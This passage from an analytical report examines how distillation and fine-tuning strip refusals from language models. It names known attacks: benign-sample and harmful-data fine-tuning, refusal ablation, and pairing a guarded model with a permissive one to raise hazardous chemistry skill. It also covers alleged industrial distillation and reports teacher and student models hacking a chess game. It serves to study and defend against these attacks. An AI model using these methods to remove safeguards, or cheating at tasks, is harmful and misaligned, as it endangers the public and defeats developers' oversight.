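Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect with cheating at chess. Their teacher tried to hack the game in every attempt, and Qwen students trained on its number sequences did so in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the text alone would have been enough to produce the effect.

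### Safety loss in ordinary distillation

A student model can become less safe even when its teacher is safer than it is and nobody intends harm. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make three small models refuse harmful requests in more languages. They trained the models on mostly safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. In a separate test, o1-mini complied with only 3.1% of prompts.

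| Student | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent across several training runs, but the one for Llama could easily be due to chance. All three models also scored five to eight percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics.

Simply imitating o1-mini should have made the students safer. One likely problem is that about a third of its answers engaged carefully with a sensitive subject, such as a controversial piece of history, instead of plainly refusing. A small model may learn to engage with such subjects without learning to do so carefully. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The researchers also suggest that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training and amplified o1-mini's own rare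 failures, but they offer less direct evidence for this.

The format of the training examples can matter as much as their content. Chat models normally receive text inside a prompt template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones using harmless instructions, with and without the template. On a test called SORRY-Bench, a small Gemma model's attack success rate rose by 35.3 points with the template and by 3.1 points without it.

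The Gemma student's attack success rate rose by 35 points when both student and teacher used the template, but by only 2.3 points when the student alone used it and 0.9 when the teacher alone did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but the combination seems to matter most.

The teacher may not have been the main cause. Training the same Gemma model with the template on the dataset's reference answers, without a teacher's probabilities, raised its rate by 37.1 points. Harmless instructions, like harmless reasoning data, can be enough to weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that general instruction datasets usually weakened refusals, while datasets for a single narrow task mostly did not.

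### Permissiveness, skill and kinship

For an openly harmful dataset, what matters most is how willing the generator is to comply, because a model that refuses supplies no harmful answers to train on. The generator and target don't need to be related, since GPT-4 and the models in *Shadow Alignment* all stopped refusing after training on answers from another company's model.

The generator's skill matters if the attacker wants to teach the target something it doesn't know. Unlocking knowledge that a capable target already has takes a much less skilled generator, though how much less is uncertain without a direct comparison of generators.

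When the data looks harmless, it matters whether the two models belong to the same family. A Qwen model fine-tuned on everyday answers from an uncensored Qwen model could pick up much of that model's compliance without any harmful examples. Answers from an unrelated model would probably pass on less. But results from Draganov and colleagues and from Dong and colleagues show that a difference in model family is a poor safeguard. Dong and colleagues found that a Gemma student could pick up a false identity from a Qwen teacher's data.

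Testing the generator for a trait doesn't fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that generators with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how they had acquired those preferences. Some versions of a model were also good at passing on a preference but poor at picking one up. The result also depends on how susceptible the target is. On the same 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues measured a misalignment score of 0.565 for Ministral and 0.079 for Gemma 4.

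## Can a well-guarded model be the supplier?

A model that refuses every harmful request can still help make another model more dangerous. In the attack on GPT-4, a permissive model wrote the data that trained GPT-4 to comply, and GPT-4 already had the knowledge. A well-guarded model can supply the knowledge instead. Someone can ask it harmless technical questions and train an uncensored model on the answers, which makes the uncensored model better at the harmful tasks it would already help with. In a January 2026 study, Kaunismaa and colleagues used this method to close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between an open-weight model and a stronger closed one.

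### The chemistry experiment

The researchers used four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with between 8 and 72 billion parameters. For each, they downloaded a version from Hugging Face that someone had already modified to remove its refusals. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, questions about harmless chemistry and fine-tuned the open models on its answers, using about 5,000 in most experiments. They left out substances that seemed useful for causing harm, so any improvement had to come from harmless material.

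The models were tested on eight hazardous tasks, and their answers were scored in two ways. One method counted technical keywords that strong answers tend to contain. In the other, called anchored comparison, a language model compared each part of an answer with reference answers and gave a score from 0 to 8.

To put the results on a common scale, the researchers calculated how much of the performance gap the training recovered:

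$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is the score, $W$ is the weak open model before training, $F$ is the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ is the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. If the open model scores 1.0 before training and 2.0 after, and the strong model scores 3.5, then training recovered 1.0 of the 2.5-point gap, or 40%. A result of 100% means the open model matched the strong model, and a negative result means training lowered its score. The researchers calculated this percentage for each task and averaged the results.

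Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most by anchored comparison, at 38.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered the least, at 24.7%. Keyword counts gave higher figures, from 34.2% for Gemma 2 27B to 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on answers the open model had written itself, helped little and sometimes hurt performance, so the improvement depended on the stronger model's answers.

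The lower figures are more reliable. When human experts compared 120 pairs of answers, anchored comparison matched their preferences 88% of the time, compared with 75% for keyword counts and 72% for always picking the longer answer. The keywords also came from another Claude model's answers, so a model trained on Claude's writing could learn the vocabulary without getting the chemistry right.

Even anchored comparison caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers inserted into good answers. One mistake can make a procedure useless, so recovering 40% of the measured gap may help less in a laboratory.

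### Stronger generators, more data

The same Llama model gained very different amounts from different training data:

| Generator | Training data | Gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, main dataset | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Harmless answers | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, second dataset | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful answers | 50.9% |

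Each new model in the Anthropic and OpenAI families wrote better training data than the one before. The 71.1% for Claude Opus 4 still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model in the formula, so it doesn't show that Llama came close to Opus 4 itself. The average is also raised by one task on which Llama recovered about 180% of the gap. The other seven tasks averaged about 56%.

Scores on some tasks kept rising up to 10,000 examples, while scores on others levelled off at 500. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues say a significant improvement takes about 1,000 examples. That is more than the few hundred that can remove refusals, but it is still a small dataset.

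The last two rows of the table show how much protection Claude's safeguards gave. Someone limited to harmless answers got about two-thirds of the improvement available from harmful ones. A better generator more than offset this reduction, as harmless answers from Opus 4 improved Llama more than harmful answers from the older Claude did. A version of the method also worked against a system with strict filters, recovering 49.0% of the gap with the filters and 47.2% without them.

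The subject of the training data had a large effect. Harmless chemistry close to the test tasks recovered 33.7% of the gap. Two more distant branches of chemistry recovered 7.4% and 11.2%, and biology 16.9%, although the answers were similar in length and format. This is good evidence that the model learned some chemistry and wasn't just imitating Claude's style. It's also mildly encouraging for defenders, who might only need to restrict a narrow range of subjects, though ordinary customers have legitimate reasons to ask about those too.

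The experiment covers one field. The slides leave open whether the method would work in biology, where success may depend more on factual knowledge. The size of the gap will also vary with the starting model. Llama 3.3 was already well behind the best closed models when the study came out, and someone who starts with one of today's leading open-weight models has less to gain.

### Combining two models without training

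*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already shown that two models, without any fine-tuning, could together do what neither would or could do alone. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A person can give the difficult part to a strong, guarded model and the easy part to a weak, permissive one. Because the strong model never receives a harmful request, even perfect refusals wouldn't prevent this.

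In one experiment, Claude 3 models wrote programs and weaker open-weight models added deliberate security flaws to them. GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the flaw, across 300 combinations of program and flaw.

| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
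| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B's success rate rose from 3.3% to 42.7%, the largest gain in the paper, but Mixtral, which could already do the task a quarter of the time, gained only six points from the best Claude model.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either model improves, but their evidence is stronger for improvements to the weaker model. Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, while replacing Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, with Opus, the largest, raised scores by only a few points and in one case lowered the score by one. Kaunismaa and colleagues later found a much clearer benefit from stronger suppliers, but they studied a different field and used training.

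The strong model's developer also has more chance to intervene when someone combines models than when someone fine-tunes an open one. Someone who combines models has to go back to the strong one for every new task, and its developer can close the account. After fine-tuning, the skill is in the open model's parameters, so the person no longer needs the strong model and can share the fine-tuned model with anyone.

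### American accusations and Chinese replies

Since February 2026, American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese AI companies of doing something similar on a vast scale by training models on American models' answers. The alleged aim is to build commercially competitive models cheaply. But if the new models acquire the American models' skills without their safeguards, the effect on safety could be the same as in the chemistry experiment.

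Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February, when it reported 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had evidence DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In June, Lawfare described a letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

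The numbers grew in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
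| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The Alibaba total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added. The Alibaba total is about 30,000 times the number of examples in the main chemistry experiment. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a service reselling access to American models, apparently to collect such records itself. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 from Moonshot in ten days, so that customers who thought they were using a Chinese model received Claude's answers.

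Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Their advisory names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and covers distillation of OpenAI, Google and xAI models as well as Claude. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Semafor, 2026).

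China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

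None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment on the June letter. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology.

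The ministry has a point about the technique, which American companies use on their own models every day. But it doesn't answer the charge that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and stolen payment details to get around access restrictions. The published evidence for that charge comes mainly from the accusers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and information from other companies, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. The government advisory isn't fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

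The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. This error is a reason to treat the advisory's lists of models with caution, though it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

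### Do safeguards pass along with skill?

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it said that the safeguards "do not transfer". It referred to its own research but published no figures. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, went further. It says that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* covered the memo for the Associated Press in April.

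Nobody needs to strip out safeguards, because a model refuses only when someone asks it for something harmful. A company that trains its own model on answers about coding and mathematics gives it few or no refusals to copy. Other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, are separate from the model, so its answers can't pass them on to another one.

Small experiments support Anthropic's general claim. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. Llama gave unsafe answers to 46% of 50 harmful medical requests before this training and to 86% after it. Meditron gave unsafe answers to 66% of the same requests.

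This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Meditron answered two-thirds of the requests unsafely and so is a poor stand-in for a well-guarded model. Fine-tuning on harmless text also often weakens refusals, whoever wrote the text, and the three figures can't separate that effect from the effect of copying Meditron. Budathoki and colleagues saw a similar loss after harmless distillation in several model families. These studies show that a student can lose safeguards it already had, which is worse than failing to gain the teacher's.

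A student model can learn its teacher's refusals if the training data includes them. In *ThinkSafe*, a small DeepSeek model's average harmfulness score fell by 14.3 percentage points after it trained on safety data from a Qwen model of similar size. But training on another family's safety data consistently damaged reasoning, so a company that mainly wants a capable model has a reason to leave such data out. Including it doesn't always work either, since none of the three students that Zhang and colleagues trained on o1-mini's answers became safer.

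A distilled model's safety therefore depends mostly on what its own developer does afterwards. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Yet government testers found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. That fits the claim that safeguards don't transfer, but responsibility is hard to assign because Moonshot may simply have put little effort into its own safety training.

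Anthropic makes the broader claim that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves everything. This is harder to reconcile with the chemistry experiment, in which Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on more distant subjects helped little. Both could be true, since millions of exchanges with reasoning traces may teach more general skill than a few thousand ordinary answers. Without Anthropic's figures, the chemistry experiment is the better evidence.

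### Willingness from one model, skill from another

A well-guarded model can supply the skill that a permissive model lacks, so the most permissive model is not the only one to worry about. In the chemistry experiment, the permissive model was easy to find but not very good at the tasks, and the stronger model would have refused them. The danger came from combining the two. A list of models ranked by how often they comply with harmful requests would have placed the stronger model near the safe end, even though it supplied the skill.

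The supplier's safeguards still matter, as the one-third reduction that Kaunismaa and colleagues measured shows. According to Anthropic's September report, researchers at Z.ai wanted to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable before releasing their GLM 5.3 model. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If this account is right, someone looking for skill also looks for weak safeguards, but only among models capable enough to be worth copying.

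There are far fewer of those models than uncensored ones, so controls on the supply of skill have fewer sources to cover. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies could check customers' identities and reserve advanced scientific help for those they have vetted. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful as training data than the full text, and asks some suspicious accounts to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but this could also give worse answers to customers a company wrongly suspects.

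Kaunismaa and colleagues also want developers of open-weight models to test, before release, how much a model could gain from a stronger model's answers. The results can go out of date quickly. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap with one Claude model's answers and 71.1% with a later one's, though Llama hadn't changed. An open-weight model can be safe by the standards of the day when it is released, and another company's well-guarded model can make it more dangerous a year later.

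## Does the least-guarded model set the safety of the rest?

The least-guarded model only partly determines the safety of the rest. Someone who wants harmful training data needs just one model that will write it, so stronger refusals in the other models do little to prevent them from getting it. But the harm that person can then do depends on the most capable model they can retrain, and they can usually retrain it without using a less-guarded model to write the data.

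People often use the claim to mean something simpler, that a person refused by one model can ask another. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that strong safeguards on closed models protect very little while anyone can download a capable open-weight model that lacks them. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

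The claim about training data is stronger, because if training on a permissive model's answers can remove a guarded model's safeguards, the person isn't limited to the permissive model's own abilities.

### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's separate efforts can combine into a shared benefit in different ways. Economists had usually assumed that the efforts add up. In what Hirshleifer called the weakest-link case, the smallest effort sets the result for everyone. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote this as:

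$$X = \min_i x_i$$

Here $X$ is the amount of the benefit available to the community, and $x_i$ is what person $i$ contributes. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, so the minimum becomes a maximum.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these ideas to computer security, using the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the total work put into it, everyone's effort counts. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the height of that point counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

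The supply of harmful data fits the weakest-link case because an attacker will go to the model with the weakest safeguards, and the strength of those safeguards affects whether the attacker can get the data. The attacker also needs a target, and will want the most capable model they can retrain. That model's capability determines how much harm the data can unlock.

Strengthening the weakest model also helps only until another model becomes the weakest. If three models' safeguards rate 1, 2 and 9, raising the first to 9 lifts the minimum only to 2.

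An encouraging result from economics probably doesn't carry over to AI models. In theory, people should shirk least in the weakest-link case, because anyone who shirks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. But the result assumes that everyone wants the shared benefit, and someone who publishes an uncensored model is removing safeguards on purpose. Varian also shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people with differing costs join it, and 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models.

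### An illustration with three models

Suppose there are only three models, and give each a made-up score for how much it could help with harmful tasks if it were willing:

- Model A has no safeguards and a skill of 40.
- Model B has safeguards, but outsiders can retrain it. Its skill is 70.
- Model C has safeguards, and outsiders can't retrain it. Its skill is 90.

The reachable harm $H$ is the skill of the best model that will help:

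$$H = \max_{j \in R} s_j$$

$s_j$ is the skill of model $j$, and $R$ is the set of models that already comply or can be made to comply. A is in $R$ as long as it exists, B joins once someone retrains it, and C never joins.

| Situation | Models that help | Reachable harm |
|---|---|---|
| A exists, and nobody retrains B | A | 40 |
| A exists, and someone retrains B on A's answers | A and B | 70 |
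| A is gone, and nothing else works on B | None | 0 |
| A is gone, but another source or method works on B | B | 70 |

The least-guarded model doesn't set the safety of every other model. A's answers raise the reachable harm from 40 to 70, but they don't make C's 90 reachable. C isn't entirely harmless, since Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that a guarded model's harmless answers can make an unguarded one more skilled. Removing A brings the reachable harm down to zero if A was the only way to unlock B. If there is another way, removing A doesn't reduce the harm from an attacker willing to use that method.

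Data transfer matters most when B is much more skilled than A. In the illustration, it adds the difference between their skills, which is 30 points. If A's skill were 65, it would add only five. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months. As that lead shrinks, a permissive open-weight model becomes more dangerous on its own, and an attacker gains less by using it to remove another model's safeguards.

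### Harmless data that removes refusals

Whether removing A would help depends on what else can remove B's safeguards, and harmless data is one possibility. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets weakens refusals somewhat. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that a small, deliberately chosen part of such a dataset damages safety far more than the whole dataset does.

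They used two public datasets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Stanford researchers built Alpaca to train their model of the same name, and Databricks employees wrote Dolly by hand. The team removed anything that looked harmful and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different selections of what remained. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

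| Training data | Score with Alpaca | Score with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Training on openly harmful examples gave an average score of 3.55, so the selected harmless ones did about as much damage. This comparison probably understates the effect of harmful data. At that average, at most 64% of the answers can have received the top score, but in *Shadow Alignment* the same model complied with almost every harmful question after training on 100 harmful pairs.

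Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safeguards of Llama models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. Most of the damage remained after further training on 2,000 ordinary examples, but adding as few as five examples of safe responses to the training data reduced it.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, tested 16 models. They trained 13 open-weight models on 1,000 harmless examples, each with a small, harmless change to its answer. On one set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 94.4% to 33.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.6% to 43.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Training on the same examples without the change left Llama at 88.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning explains only a little of the drop.

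The other three models were closed, and their owners don't let outsiders retrain every parameter, so Guo and colleagues used the full dataset of 52,000 examples instead of 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe responses fell from 99.6% to 54.0%.

Harmless data seems to remove safeguards less thoroughly than harmful data. At least a third of the responses from the three models above were still safe, while GPT-4 answered 95% of harmful requests after training on a Llama model's answers. Some models also became less capable. In Guo and colleagues' study, gpt-oss became much worse at writing database queries, although Google's Gemma 2 models kept most of their skill.

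In late 2023, something close to a real test of removing the source showed that blocking one harmful dataset had not made GPT-4 safe to retrain. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI was now blocking the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used to remove GPT-4's refusals, and that it also rejected harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. But OpenAI accepted 100 safe answers from the same collection, and training on them raised the share of GPT-4's responses with the highest harmfulness rating from 0.8% to 71.2%.

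The 71.2% may overstate how often the retrained GPT-4 would comply with plainly worded requests, because the researchers worded the test requests to encourage compliance. Another of the retrained models complied with 80.8% of requests worded this way but only 3.5% of plainly worded ones. Still, the training clearly weakened GPT-4's safeguards, since the original model refused the same test requests. Training on ordinary harmless data had almost no effect, as GPT-4 complied with just 1.3% of requests after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples.

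### The target's own answers, stored data and direct editing

The target model can also write its own training material. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed models' safety training using a single harmful prompt with no answer attached. According to Microsoft (2026), where the researchers work, the model generates several responses to the prompt, and the training uses a technique that normally makes models safer. The researchers changed which responses the technique rewards. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* reports that the method worked on 15 models.

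OpenAI also didn't need another model to write the training data when it removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding compliance. Yu and colleagues' most effective dataset used reasoning traces derived from the target model. Rewarding a model's own responses requires control over the training method, which anyone who downloads the model has, but a customer who can only upload example answers doesn't.

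An attacker can also use harmful answers that someone published years ago, or edit the target's parameters directly. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared these two approaches on six open-weight models. The retrained versions learned from a dataset that included harmful examples derived from PKU-SafeRLHF. The edited versions had undergone refusal ablation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

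| Model | Original | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning version | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |

Editing and retraining each removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. Editing reduced the models' other abilities by 2.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for retraining. The edited models were also 27.7% more successful at writing jailbreak prompts for other models. Retraining made models worse at sticking to the facts. Originally, 54.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries contradicted or went beyond the source text, compared with 96.7% after retraining and 43.3% after editing.

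Part of the damage from retraining probably came from Halloran's dataset, which was mostly harmless text that had nothing to do with answering requests. GPT-4 lost at most three points on standard tests after training on short harmful answers. Editing also failed almost completely on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which still refused 70.6% of requests. Retraining can therefore work better than editing even when an attacker has the weights, but in this case old, published data was enough.

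### What a permissive generator still adds

Permissive generators are cheap. In the attack on GPT-4, the Llama model's answers cost about $2. A person could write ten harmful answers in an afternoon, which was enough for the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But the 340 pairs in the GPT-4 dataset would have taken much longer to write by hand, since they contained about as many words as a short novel.

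Someone with a permissive model can also generate data that stored datasets may lack, such as reasoning traces, examples in another language or on a new subject, or examples in the format a new target model requires. If a company learns to recognise a published dataset, as OpenAI did with Zhan and colleagues' data, the permissive model can write a different one.

A permissive model with rare expertise can also teach the target something new, which weight editing can't do. But a small uncensored model that complies with every request has little to teach a larger one, so this concern doesn't apply to a model just because it is the least guarded.

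Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much, if at all, the need for training data holds attackers back. The training itself is not much of an obstacle. They note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Data doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to removing refusals either, since a few hundred examples are enough and many are already public. It is more likely to be an obstacle to teaching a dangerous skill, which can take thousands of expert answers.

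### What gpt-oss added to the models already available

The three-model illustration uses made-up scores. OpenAI tried to measure something similar before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it, and how much that would add to what people could already do with other open-weight models. In the terms of the illustration, the amount a new model adds is:

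$$M = \max(0,\; s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}})$$

$s_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's skill after retraining, and $s_{\text{best}}$ is the skill of the best model an attacker can already get. If only A is available, releasing B adds 30 points. If an equally retrainable model with a skill of 68 already exists, releasing B adds two.

The researchers simulated an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They compared it with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

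In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in lab protocols. On long questions about creating biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three rivals. It clearly beat them at troubleshooting experiments, but so did gpt-oss without the extra training. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek when both could search the web.

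The hacking results were less worrying. Training on 264 security puzzles hardly improved the model, which had never refused such tasks. No version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints, and neither could o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would cause limited net new harm, and OpenAI released the model.

Because the researchers compared gpt-oss with rival models they hadn't retrained, they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

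Measuring only what each model adds can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose the best available model has a skill of 40 and each new release adds five points. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but after six releases the reachable harm would be 70. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering the total risk.

The comparison quickly became outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro when it tested the open-weight models most likely to lead in cyber skills in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so often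 that the testers couldn't finish the cyber test.

The finding that gpt-oss adds little is therefore probably even truer now that stronger open-weight models are available. When it came out, the study was also reassuring because even the retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level in biology. CAISI has since found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability isn't the same as skill in biology, but it is no longer safe to assume that open-weight models fall below the "High" level.

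GLM-5.2 also does not fit the illustration neatly, because it is closer to a version of A with a skill of 80. Someone with access to such a model would have little reason to use its answers to unlock B.

### When guarding the weakest generator helps

Better safeguards on A always reduce the harm people can do with A itself, at least until someone removes them. They protect B from a determined attacker only if the attacker has no practical way to remove B's safeguards without A's answers. This is very unlikely if B is an open-weight model, because the attacker can also edit B's weights or use stored data or B's own answers. It is more plausible if B is a closed model whose owner sells fine-tuning and blocks known harmful datasets. But fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards of GPT-4 in 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, so the owner would also have to address that risk.

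Guarding A can still make an attack more expensive, by the difference in cost between using A's answers and using the next cheapest method. That difference is small when the next method is a free download. It would be larger if A had rare expertise that no other permissive model could nearly match.

Nobody can recall the copies once a model's weights are public, so its developer can do most to safeguard it before release. A company that keeps its weights private can still improve the safeguards later. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. Which closed model is least guarded may therefore change from month to month.

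The law could push developers to do more. Varian finds that in weakest-link cases, a better rule sets a standard of care for everyone and makes those who fall short liable, since making one party pay for every failure isn't enough. A standard of care might influence companies that release models under their own names, but it would have much less effect on anonymous hobbyists who remove safeguards.

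In the illustration, making B impossible to retrain would cut the reachable harm from 70 to 40, whatever sources of data exist. Making A refuse would be as certain to reduce the harm only if no other source of data remained.

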